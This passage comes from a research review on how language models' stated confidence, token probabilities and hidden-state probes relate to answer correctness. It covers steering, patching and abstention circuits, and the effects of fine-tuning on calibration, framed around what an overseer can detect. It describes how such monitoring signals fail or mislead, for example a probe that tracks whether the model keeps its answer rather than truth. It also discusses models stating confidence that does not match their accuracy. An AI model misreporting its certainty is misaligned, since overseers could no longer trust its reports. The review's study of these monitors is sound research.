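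Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction, and little from where the answer started. This fits Lin and colleagues' objection that token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording, since a different instruction can make the model favour a different phrasing of the same fact. When the model answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, which left little room for paraphrase, AUROC changed by an average of 0.043, and which method did better never changed. The ECE shift also shrank to 0.057 or less for four of the five models.

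The rule for marking answers correct also affects the comparison, mainly in the bare context. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer changed the difference in ECE between the two methods by 0.181 in the bare context, but by only 0.005 in the "Guess:" context. Suppose a model has a token score of 0.15, a stated confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.60. The token score is off by 0.45 and the stated confidence by 0.30. If a stricter marking rule lowers accuracy to 0.50, these errors become 0.35 and 0.40, and the token score is now closer to the accuracy. If the token score is 0.73 instead, both scores are above the accuracy, so the stricter rule adds 0.10 to both errors and the difference between them stays the same.

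When a model rates its own answers, Kim and Kang recommend reading the token probability in the prompt that produced the answer, because it ranked answers better there than in the bare context. An overseer should set the acceptance threshold in that same prompt, since a threshold of 0.65 would have quite a different effect on scores that average 0.15.

They also tested how a model rates answers supplied by somebody else. On TriviaQA, the standard form of a correct answer received 0.114 more stated confidence than another accepted form. The difference between a correct answer and another model's wrong answer was about half as large, at 0.056, and in 68% of those pairs the correct answer received the same confidence or less. When a model had answered wrongly itself, it gave its wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one. One model's stated confidence is therefore a weak check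 on another model's answers, at least without training like that which Li and colleagues gave ConfTuner.

### The same answers later in a conversation

A user's next message can also affect the measures differently. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) had models answer short factual questions, then sent a follow-up message and recorded four measures before and after it. Tran trained the linear probe only on the first answers and did not update it afterward.

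On Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation continued, even when accuracy stayed the same or improved. Sequence probability, the probability the model assigns to the answer's wording, often rose over the same messages, perhaps because the model was repeating itself. P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true, barely changed in most cases, but it fell by 0.85 on average when the user suggested a wrong answer and the model switched to it. One message could therefore improve the calibration of stated confidence, worsen that of sequence probability and leave that of P(True) unchanged.

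The probe's behaviour is the most awkward for an overseer. Tran looked at 81 wrong answers, covering 80 distinct questions, that stayed wrong after the user asked again. The probe's score, where a higher value should mean the answer is more likely to be right, rose on 79 of those questions. It also rose when the model switched to a correct answer. On this model, the score seems to have tracked whether the model kept its answer rather than whether the answer was true. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern after some cleaning of its answers, but four other models did not show it on new questions. These results are a reason to test a probe on later turns before using it there, but they don't show that all probes behave this way.

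When given the option to abstain, Qwen2.5-7B did so on 94% of the questions it kept getting wrong, but also on 62% of those it kept getting right.

### Do hidden states know more than the model says?

Probes can predict whether an answer is right, but researchers disagree about whether they add anything to what an overseer could learn without access to the hidden states. The last hidden state determines the token probabilities, and these determine the text under greedy decoding. Each step can lose information but can't add any, so how much a probe can add in principle depends on how much is lost.

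In the influential paper *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on the hidden states at the exact tokens of the answer, and it detected errors better than existing techniques. They concluded that models encode information about the truthfulness of what they write, but found that the classifiers transferred only between tasks that needed similar skills. In a later study, several of the same researchers scored candidate answers from hidden states and from token probabilities, and found an average relative gap of 40% in favour of the hidden states.

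Servedio et al. (2025) objected that studies of truthfulness in hidden states often used unrealistic synthetic statements, which limits what those studies can show about text the model generates itself.

In one case the researchers changed their own conclusion. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, took 50 questions and computed, for each one,

difference = hidden state after the correct answer − average hidden state after the wrong answers

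The method averaged these differences into a single direction and scored a new answer by how far its hidden state pointed that way. In the paper's first version, this score picked the correct option more often than token probability did. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 61.1% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and from 44.4% to 66.5% for Gemma-2-2B. On TruthfulQA, the gains were 38 to 52 percentage points.

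The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. Its current abstract covers 12 models and reports that hidden states did worse than the model's output in all 36 comparisons, with TruthfulQA as the exception. That exception makes sense, because a model that has learned to continue text may well give a popular misconception a high probability. The original baseline may have been too easy to beat, since it scored each option by the probability of its wording.

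### What simpler predictors can do

A probe's score means little without a baseline that doesn't use the hidden states. The audit compared the probe with TF-IDF, which counts the words in the question and gives more weight to rare ones. In 9 of 11 comparisons on factual questions, the probe did not beat TF-IDF at the layer where the probe first became informative. The signal at that layer may reflect only the kind of question asked.

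Hidden states from a different model are a stronger baseline. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) used a model's hidden state at the end of a question to predict whether the model would answer correctly, then made the same prediction using the hidden state of another model reading the same question. The other model's states worked as well for all three models tested on mathematics, and about as well for two of the three on factual questions.

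Kadavath and colleagues, and Srey and colleagues, had also found that predictors built on one model worked well for another. But Ashuach and colleagues noticed that the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If one model's hidden states predict its own success, they therefore mostly predict the other's too.

They therefore tested the same probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, probes on a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% over probes on the other model's, in all nine combinations of model and question set. On mathematics there was still no advantage. This is decent evidence that models have some private information about which facts they can recall. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret because the choice of questions puts the other model's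 probe at a disadvantage. The two models always have opposite results on these questions, so any sign in the other model's hidden states that it will succeed is misleading about whether the first model will.

The answer's text can also reveal errors. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), models wrote the conclusion of a logical argument. The paper compared probes on the models' hidden states with a baseline that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete. Two strong models judged whether the answers were correct. On Qwen3-4B, the visible features reached AUROCs of 0.947 under a strict standard of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one, while the probes reached 0.818 and 0.837. The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be recognized from the text alone.

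The keyword-based labels were also unreliable. Villuri and colleagues found that keyword matching marked 15.7% of answers as correct, while the strict judges marked only 5.5%. Keyword matching depends on surface features of the text, so a probe that has learned those features will seem to detect correctness. This false signal persisted even when the probe was applied to new arguments, a test that researchers often use to show that a probe has found something general.

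### What token probabilities already contain

To remove clues in the answer's text, Villuri and colleagues gave models a conclusion and asked them to answer YES or NO to whether it followed from the premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others contained one change that made it invalid. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so its answers gave no information about validity. Yet a linear probe, tested on forms of argument it hadn't seen, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

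This looks like striking support for hidden knowledge. But Villuri and colleagues also computed

margin = logit of YES − logit of NO

which is a version of P(True) for a supplied conclusion, before conversion to a probability. The margin needs no training and had an AUROC of 0.887. The model gave valid conclusions higher margins than invalid ones, but every margin was above zero, so the answer was always YES. Moving the threshold from 0 to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, and they too worked mostly by shifting the margins.

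| Qwen3 model | Accuracy of the written answer | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| 4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| 8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of the 8B answers contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 on the smallest model to 0.008 on the largest. In the larger models, an overseer with access to token probabilities would have missed little, but one who saw only the text would have missed much more.

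A small difference in AUROC can still matter for individual answers. The 4B model gave 82 wrong answers, and the probe was right about 63% of those conclusions, or about 52. The probe was right on 95.0% of all the conclusions and wrong on 60, so about 30 of its errors must be on conclusions that the model had judged correctly. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would correct about 52 errors and introduce about 30 new ones.

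Part of the probe's success also came from the plausibility of the conclusions. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe on the 0.6B model still reached an AUROC of 0.817, even though judging whether a conclusion follows requires the premises. The clearest evidence of real checking came from conclusions that used the same words with the roles swapped, where the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them.

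The probe had its largest advantage on a task that the 0.6B model could only partly do, which was judging where an ant would end up after a few moves on a grid. With two or three moves, the probe reached 0.704 and the margin 0.587. With four to six moves, neither did much better than chance, at 0.581 and 0.538, which suggests that the hidden states contained little information that any readout could use.

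Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found a similar result on ordinary text using a statistical control. Carmichael trained probes to predict each token's loss, which is high when the model gave that token a low probability, and then controlled for the model's highest token probability and the size of the hidden state. Across 14 models, this removed 60.3% of the probe's correlation with the loss on average, and between 44% and 76% for individual models.

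The correlation left after this control varied greatly between models. It was 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 3B but 0.091 for Llama 3.2 3B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and attention heads, yet their remaining correlations were 0.313 and 0.093. In one model with 1.4 billion parameters, the remaining correlation fell from 0.314 early in pretraining to 0.106 at the end, while the model kept getting better at predicting text. A probe that adds information on one model may therefore add almost none on another, even one of similar design and ability.

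These correlations concern token prediction, not whether answers are correct. Carmichael also applied the probes to question answering. They flagged 20% of the answers and caught about one in eight of the confident errors that monitoring output confidence had missed. Flagging 20% of answers at random should catch about one in five of any group of errors, so the result is impressive only if the one in eight is a share of some larger total.

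These controls weaken the claim that hidden states contain more information than the model's output, but they don't refute it. They are also consistent with the forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues, in which a probe and the model's stated probability ranked answers about equally well. Probes can do much better on targets other than an answer's correctness.

### Detecting an error and predicting its consequences

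In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) studied arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They changed the result of an earlier step to a wrong number, for example by adding one or multiplying by ten, and let the model continue from there. They then used linear probes on the hidden states to detect whether the context contained such an error. Among the problems with an error, they also used probes to predict whether it would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one.

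| Model | AUROC for detecting the error | AUROC for predicting a spoiled answer | Best detection from token probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

The detection result held when Goel and colleagues tested the probes on new problems, and it stayed above 0.91 for a type of error missing from the training data. Token probabilities were much worse at detection, so here an overseer could get information from the hidden states that the output did not provide. The comparison is slightly uneven because only the probes were trained on labelled examples.

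But the same probes were no better than chance at predicting which errors would spoil the final answer. A probe trained to detect errors gives a high score whenever an error is present, whether or not the model later recovers, so it can detect errors almost perfectly and still not predict which of the flagged problems the model will get wrong.

The evidence on prediction is more limited than the evidence on detection because there were few spoiled answers. An answer counted as spoiled only if the model had solved the original problem, and the four models without extended reasoning solved 23% to 31% of the original problems. The inserted errors lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points. A modest ability to predict spoiled answers could therefore have gone unnoticed, although five results this close to 0.50 make a strong ability unlikely.

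Stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones either. When Goel and colleagues asked four models for their confidence, the scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, and answers with the highest scores were wrong about as often as those with the lowest. When they weren't asked, the models never expressed doubt in their replies.

An overseer can still use the alarm to check the earlier steps. Goel and colleagues tried three automatic responses to it. Telling the model to recheck its work, or having it redo the previous step, made correct answers wrong about as often as it fixed wrong ones. The best response was to generate several continuations and keep the one whose hidden states the probe scored lowest for error. On Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed four answers and made none wrong, but took roughly ten times as much computation.

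## Whether stated confidence draws on the model's internal signal

A probe can find information about correctness in a model's hidden states, but the model may not use that information when it states its confidence. The two could be correlated only because both depend on how obscure the question is. To test for a causal link, researchers change an internal state, keep the question and answer fixed, and see whether the stated confidence or the decision to abstain changes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls a report grounded if changing the internal property it describes would change the report.

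Two kinds of intervention are common. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies the hidden state at one layer and token position from one run into the other. In steering, the researcher adds a vector v to the hidden state h while the model is running:

new h = h + αv, where v = average h at high confidence − average h at low confidence

A positive α pushes the model toward high confidence, and a negative α pushes it toward low confidence.

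### An estimate stored after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence only on request, at the colon after which it writes its rating, or forms an estimate earlier and retrieves it. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break, and then instructions to rate the answer in one of ten classes. The model processes text from left to right, so its computation at the line break can use the answer but not the request for a rating.

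Steering at the line break changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon also changed it, but in layers 30 to 35, as expected if the estimate passes from the line break to the colon. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect, even though a linear probe could read confidence from that token. A study that relied on probes alone would therefore have picked out a token that doesn't affect the rating.

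In the patching test, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with average values, and the ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break recovered part of the original confidence, and restoring the one at the colon recovered nearly all of it. When they moved the line break's hidden state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, even though the question and answer were the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had no such effect.

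Finally, Kumaran and colleagues blocked the colon from taking information from the question and answer. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant position did. In a shortened prompt, blocking the line break changed 21%. They conclude that the model retrieves a stored estimate rather than computing one on request. The evidence that it stores an estimate is strong, but blocking the line break left most ratings unchanged in the shortened prompt and had no effect in the original, longer one. They suggest that the information also travels through the tokens in between, and call retrieval the dominant pathway rather than the only one.

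Most of these results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering. In Magistral, disrupting the line break alone had little effect, because the reasoning text also carried information about confidence.

Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in Gemma's confidence ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign of "sophisticated self-evaluation". However, the extra information in the ratings did not make them better than the answer's average log-probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the log-probability.

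### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used linear probes to compare how three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters represent their accuracy and their stated confidence. One probe predicted how often the model would solve a problem in 50 attempts. The other predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. On new questions, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B explained up to 55% and 85% of the variance, respectively. But the cosine between their weight vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

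Random error in fitted vectors can make related directions look unrelated, as it may have for the probes that Cohen, Fahn and de Melo compared across datasets. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. A probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance, so random error is an unlikely explanation. The separation isn't complete, though, because the cosine reached +0.26 when they computed each direction as a difference between averages, as in the steering formula.

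The cosine fell as low as −0.63 when a single prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it. But their prompt asked for the confidence first, and they read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the wording of the request is a likelier cause.

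Steering along the confidence direction greatly changed the models' stated confidence. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence averaged 45% without steering, 18% with strong negative steering and 86% with strong positive steering. A direction computed on MATH also changed stated confidence on trivia and general knowledge, although Qwen's differed by only about 10 points between strong negative and strong positive steering.

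Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and chose the steering strength that should make the model state that target. The ECEs on MATH were:

| Model | Stated confidence before steering | After steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These are large improvements, but the probe estimates accuracy, and steering only makes the text agree with the probe. An overseer with access to the hidden states could read the probe directly, without generating 50 steered confidence statements per question as Miao and Ungar did. Their main comparison leaves out the probe's own score, so it doesn't show whether steering improves on the probe alone. The experiment does show that the stated confidence is easy to control through the model's internals. The large correction it needed suggests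 that these models make little use of their accuracy signal without steering.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced high stated confidence to particular components of two 3-billion-parameter models. They replaced wrong answers that the model had rated highly with the correct ones. In some cases this lowered the model's confidence, and they used those cases to find the components responsible for the difference, most of which were in the middle and late layers. Steering the top ten components lowered the expected calibration error on PopQA from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.57 to 0.06 for Llama-3.2-3B. The same approach lowered it from 0.65 to 0.07 for Qwen2.5-7B. The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions.

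Replacing the components' outputs with fixed averages reduced Llama's ECE even further, to 0.018, but the Brier score was worse than with steering, at 0.161 against 0.146. The replacement probably also removed some of the information that separated right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components respond to the answer the model has given, largely regardless of whether it is correct. However, they searched only cases where the correct answer had received less confidence than the wrong one, which favours that conclusion. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off a few attention heads also improved the calibration of token probabilities.

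### What confidence does to the decision to abstain

Internal signals of confidence also affect whether a model answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B questions with four possible answers and a fifth option for abstaining. The model abstained on 28% of the questions. Steering it toward low confidence raised that rate to 66.5%, and steering it toward high confidence lowered it to 7%.

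They attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift of probability between the abstention option and the answers. This explanation is nearly circular, because the model abstains when the abstention option is the most probable token. They had also built the steering vector by contrasting cases where an answer was much more probable than abstention with cases where it was only slightly more probable. The direction clearly controls abstention, but it could equally represent a preference for answering or a belief about being right. Steering along it also filtered out errors poorly. When steering changed from the strongest low-confidence setting to the strongest high-confidence setting, the model answered an additional 59.5% of the questions, but only about half of those answers were right. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

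In the same study, Kumaran and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, and compared its choices with its calibrated token probabilities. When the stated threshold was 46%, the model was as likely to abstain as to answer at 80% confidence, so an instruction to abstain below 80% doesn't produce an 80% threshold.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

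Stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models in that study, even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was a worse guide to correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, followed this up with a two-stage experiment. In the first stage, the model answers a question and rates its confidence, without knowing that it will later be able to abstain. In the second, it sees its answer again and either commits to showing it to a user or replies "I don't know". Kumaran then calculates

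gap = AUROC for predicting the later decision − AUROC for predicting correctness

Four models answered without extended reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. Each took two multiple-choice tests, which gives eight combinations:

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Median gap | Correctness, after removing the shared part | Decision, after removing the shared part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
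| Stated confidence (in words) | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The last two columns give each signal's median AUROCs after subtracting the part that the other can predict. The remainder of stated confidence does not predict correctness, but it still predicts whether the model will commit.

Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, showed a median gap of +0.16 for stated confidence. For these models, stated confidence was a better guide to correctness than token probability in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two, perhaps because a model that has already reasoned its way to an answer gives it a probability near 1.

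A gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence is about commitment. If someone takes an umbrella whenever they think the chance of rain is above 50%, their estimate predicts the umbrella perfectly and the rain imperfectly, even if it is honest. Kumaran recognises this problem and relies on the last two columns of the table to solve it, arguing that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither outcome. But if the model acts on its noisy estimate, the noise helps determine the action, so the remainder would predict the decision and not correctness, as in the table. The results establish that stated confidence and abstention share something unrelated to correctness, and "readiness to commit" is one reasonable name for it. Either interpretation has the same practical consequence for an overseer.

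Kumaran also probed Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the option to abstain. A linear probe there predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probe directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.01. At the end of the question, the decision probe reached only 0.68, so most of this signal appears with the answer.

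To test for a causal effect, Kumaran took the steering direction for stated confidence and removed the part it shared with the direction for token probability. Steering along the remainder toward low confidence increased abstention. Steering toward high confidence decreased abstention, but by a smaller amount, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. The part specific to token probability also affected abstention, so the decision to abstain depends on both.

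### A proposed circuit for answering or abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, searched for the components behind this choice in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their three question sets mix answerable questions with others that have no answer or lack the necessary information. Before the model writes anything, they compute

margin = highest logit of a token that starts an answer − highest logit of a token that starts an abstention

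The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

Nguyen and colleagues then scaled the output of each attention head and each layer's small network by a learned weight between 0 and 1. They trained the weights to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing all the weights toward 1 or all toward 0. The proposed circuit consists of the components whose weights didn't follow that push, a median of 5.2% of all components. They call components whose weights stayed high commitment-promoting and those whose weights stayed low abstention-promoting. The commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier in the network than the abstention-promoting ones. On this account, a model answers when it shouldn't because the later components are too weak to counteract the earlier ones.

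Amplifying the components up to threefold had these effects:

| Change | Abstains on answerable questions | Answers unanswerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Amplify commitment-promoting components | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Amplify abstention-promoting components | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Each change reduces one kind of error and increases the other, much as moving a threshold would. Removing the commitment-promoting components switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, the opposite of what their name suggests. A component's label is determined by how its contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, not by its overall direction. Removing these components also lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for random components, so their main role seems to be distinguishing the two kinds of question.

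A small network trained on the circuit's outputs chose correctly whether to answer or abstain 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the margin alone, and cut abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The same kind of network trained on random components gained almost nothing. But a detector that used full hidden states averaged about 79%, so most of the improvement doesn't require finding a circuit. The study also doesn't address wrong answers to answerable questions, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. A model could still make such errors even if it always chose correctly whether to answer.

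### Where the findings conflict, and how far they extend

These interventions all indicate that stated confidence depends on an internal state, but researchers disagree about what that state measures. The patching study describes it as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, Zhao and colleagues as a bias toward high confidence that is largely insensitive to correctness, and Kumaran as readiness to commit. The findings are easier to reconcile than these interpretations. A model can form an estimate right after its answer that draws on more than token probabilities, use that estimate to write a rating, and still be poor at telling whether the answer is right.

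Researchers disagree more seriously about whether the model has a better estimate than the one it states. Miao and Ungar think it does, and Sarfati and colleagues call overconfidence "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". In Gemma 4, however, the correctness probe did about as well as stated confidence and token probabilities combined, so the model had little hidden knowledge to report. The difference may come from the questions. Miao and Ungar's main results are on mathematics, where a model may be able to recognise a hard problem, while Kumaran's probes used obscure facts.

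The studies' findings on timing also seem to conflict. In the patching study, interventions just before the answer had no effect on the later confidence rating. In the abstention study, the hidden state at the corresponding point explained up to 39% of the variance in stated confidence, and steering it there changed whether the model abstained. But the abstention study used multiple-choice questions, so the model had already seen every option at that point, and abstaining was one of the answers it could give next.

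Results from small open models may not hold for larger ones. Even Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 differ. The directions for stated confidence and token probability had a cosine of about 0.80 in Gemma 3 and 0.35 to 0.48 in Gemma 4. They overlapped so much in Gemma 3 that Kumaran did not try to steer them separately. The detailed circuits come from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest model in any of these interventions has 35 billion. There is good behavioural evidence that stated confidence also predicts commitment better than correctness in models like GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, but no intervention has shown why it does in those models.

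Training could also change the connection between stated confidence and the internal signal. Li and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues, trained models to state better calibrated confidence, but none of the intervention studies compared a model before and after such training. Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether it would sharpen or degrade the internal signal that probes read.

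## What fine-tuning does to each measure

Every readout depends on the model's weights, which fine-tuning changes. The effect on a readout depends largely on what each stage of training rewards, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text.

### Why pretraining calibrates probabilities

In pretraining, a model's loss on each token is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This loss is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a certain word follows a certain kind of sentence 60% of the time, and treat all other words as a single alternative. A model that gives the word a probability of 0.70 has an average loss of −0.6 ln 0.70 − 0.4 ln 0.30 = 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.60 reduces the loss to 0.673. Reducing the loss in training therefore tends to make the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies.

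This argument covers single tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked when it extends to whole answers. To avoid the paraphrase problem, they sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. This is a form of agreement between samples. In a calibrated model, for example, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where it contains 70% of the answers.

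They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when its loss can't be lowered by a rule such as "whenever the leading answer has 70% of the probability, scale down all its phrasings until they have 60%". The rest of their explanation is a conjecture, which they support by proving weaker claims. They assume that pretraining already finds any such improvement that is easy to learn. The model has to start adjusting probabilities at the first token, so a rule is easy to learn if the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed, even if it doesn't know which answer is right.

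The conjecture predicts that base models (those with pretraining only) will be calibrated when they answer directly. Nakkiran and colleagues tested it in more than 650 experiments on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. More capable models were no better calibrated than weaker ones.

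Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident. For example, if 60% of the samples reach the right answer on every question, the largest group is always right, but its share is only 60%. The conjecture doesn't apply to these models because they usually can't predict their final answer before working through the problem.

### Training on rewards and preferences

Developers usually follow pretraining with training on rewards or human preferences, which can have a different optimum. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has 40%, and the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives A with probability q, its expected reward is

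0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The expected reward is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the model to answer A every time. Its accuracy rises from 52% at q = 0.6 to 60%, but the token probability and the agreement between samples now both indicate 100% confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time. Not every reward has this effect. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward stated confidence with a version of the Brier score, and the calibration of that confidence improved.

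Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses with the logarithmic loss, and that fine-tuned version after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to make the preferred one of two responses relatively more probable. Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. Many of the other post-trained models in their experiments were also miscalibrated, mostly through overconfidence.

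OpenAI had reported the same pattern in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4: the pretrained model was well calibrated, and post-training made its calibration worse. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Asking a model to state its confidence therefore looked like a way to get better-calibrated estimates after post-training.

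However, post-training can make stated confidence worse as well. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question. They also tested the tuned models with and without the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's messages from the assistant's. The average expected calibration errors (ECEs) over the six models were:

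| Measure | Base model | Tuned, no chat template | Tuned, chat template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated confidence in words | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

All four measures worsened by 0.16 to 0.22, mostly because of the fine-tuning rather than the template. Stated confidence was badly calibrated even before fine-tuning, presumably because nothing in pretraining requires the number a model writes to match its accuracy.

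The table is less useful for comparing the methods. For the last three rows, the model rated each of the four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers it rated were wrong. A model that gave every option 86% would have an ECE of 0.61. The letter probabilities can't all be that high, because they have to sum to 1 across the options.

The smallest Gemma model shows how far the letter probabilities can move. Its ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42 with training and the template, while its accuracy rose from 49% to 58%. An ECE of 0.42 at that accuracy means that the model gave almost all its probability to whichever letter it chose, as in the calculation with A and B. (The paper describes these scores as covering all four options, but the Brier scores are too high for that, so they probably cover only the chosen one.)

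Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that the tuned models rated an answer more highly when it appeared in the assistant's message than in the user's. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for words. They suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence, which lowered the ECE by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26, respectively.

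This is easy to try, but the experiment probably overstates the benefit. When three quarters of the rated answers are wrong, almost anything that lowers confidence improves calibration. The answers these models actually chose were right 58% to 83% of the time, so lowering confidence in them would help less and could make the models underconfident.

### Supervised fine-tuning on a new task

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers with the same logarithmic loss as pretraining. The loss is still proper, but only for the text the model is trained on. If a developer repeats a small set of examples several times, the model can lower its loss by memorizing them and giving each answer a probability near 1. Supervised fine-tuning therefore does not ensure calibration on new questions.

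*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured what this training does to 12 scores that use token probabilities, agreement between samples, or both. It covered six models and three tasks: translation from English to Afrikaans, finding answers in a passage (SQuAD), and school mathematics (GSM8K). Of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, calibration became worse in 112 (43 of them statistically significant) and improved in 104 (47 significant). The paper concludes that calibration shifts a great deal and that nobody can predict the direction from the original model.

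What the paper calls calibration is a ranking measure. It rejects answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. The prediction-rejection ratio is then

PRR = (area under the score's curve − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

A score that put every answer in the right order would have a PRR of 1 even if all its values were far too high, so these results measure discrimination rather than calibration in the strict sense.

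The counts also mix scores that rise with confidence, such as average token probability, with scores that rise with uncertainty, such as entropy, and the paper calculates PRR for both without reversing the sign of either. For the BART model on SQuAD, training raised the PRR of token probability by 0.626 and lowered that of entropy by 0.638. Both changes are improvements, since high entropy became a better sign of a bad answer, but the second is counted as a deterioration.

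Reversing the sign of the uncertainty scores gives a different picture. For the nine scores other than the hybrids, which combine probability and agreement, the results are:

| Task | Ranking improved | Ranking became worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | 53 | 1 |
| Translation | 45 | 9 |
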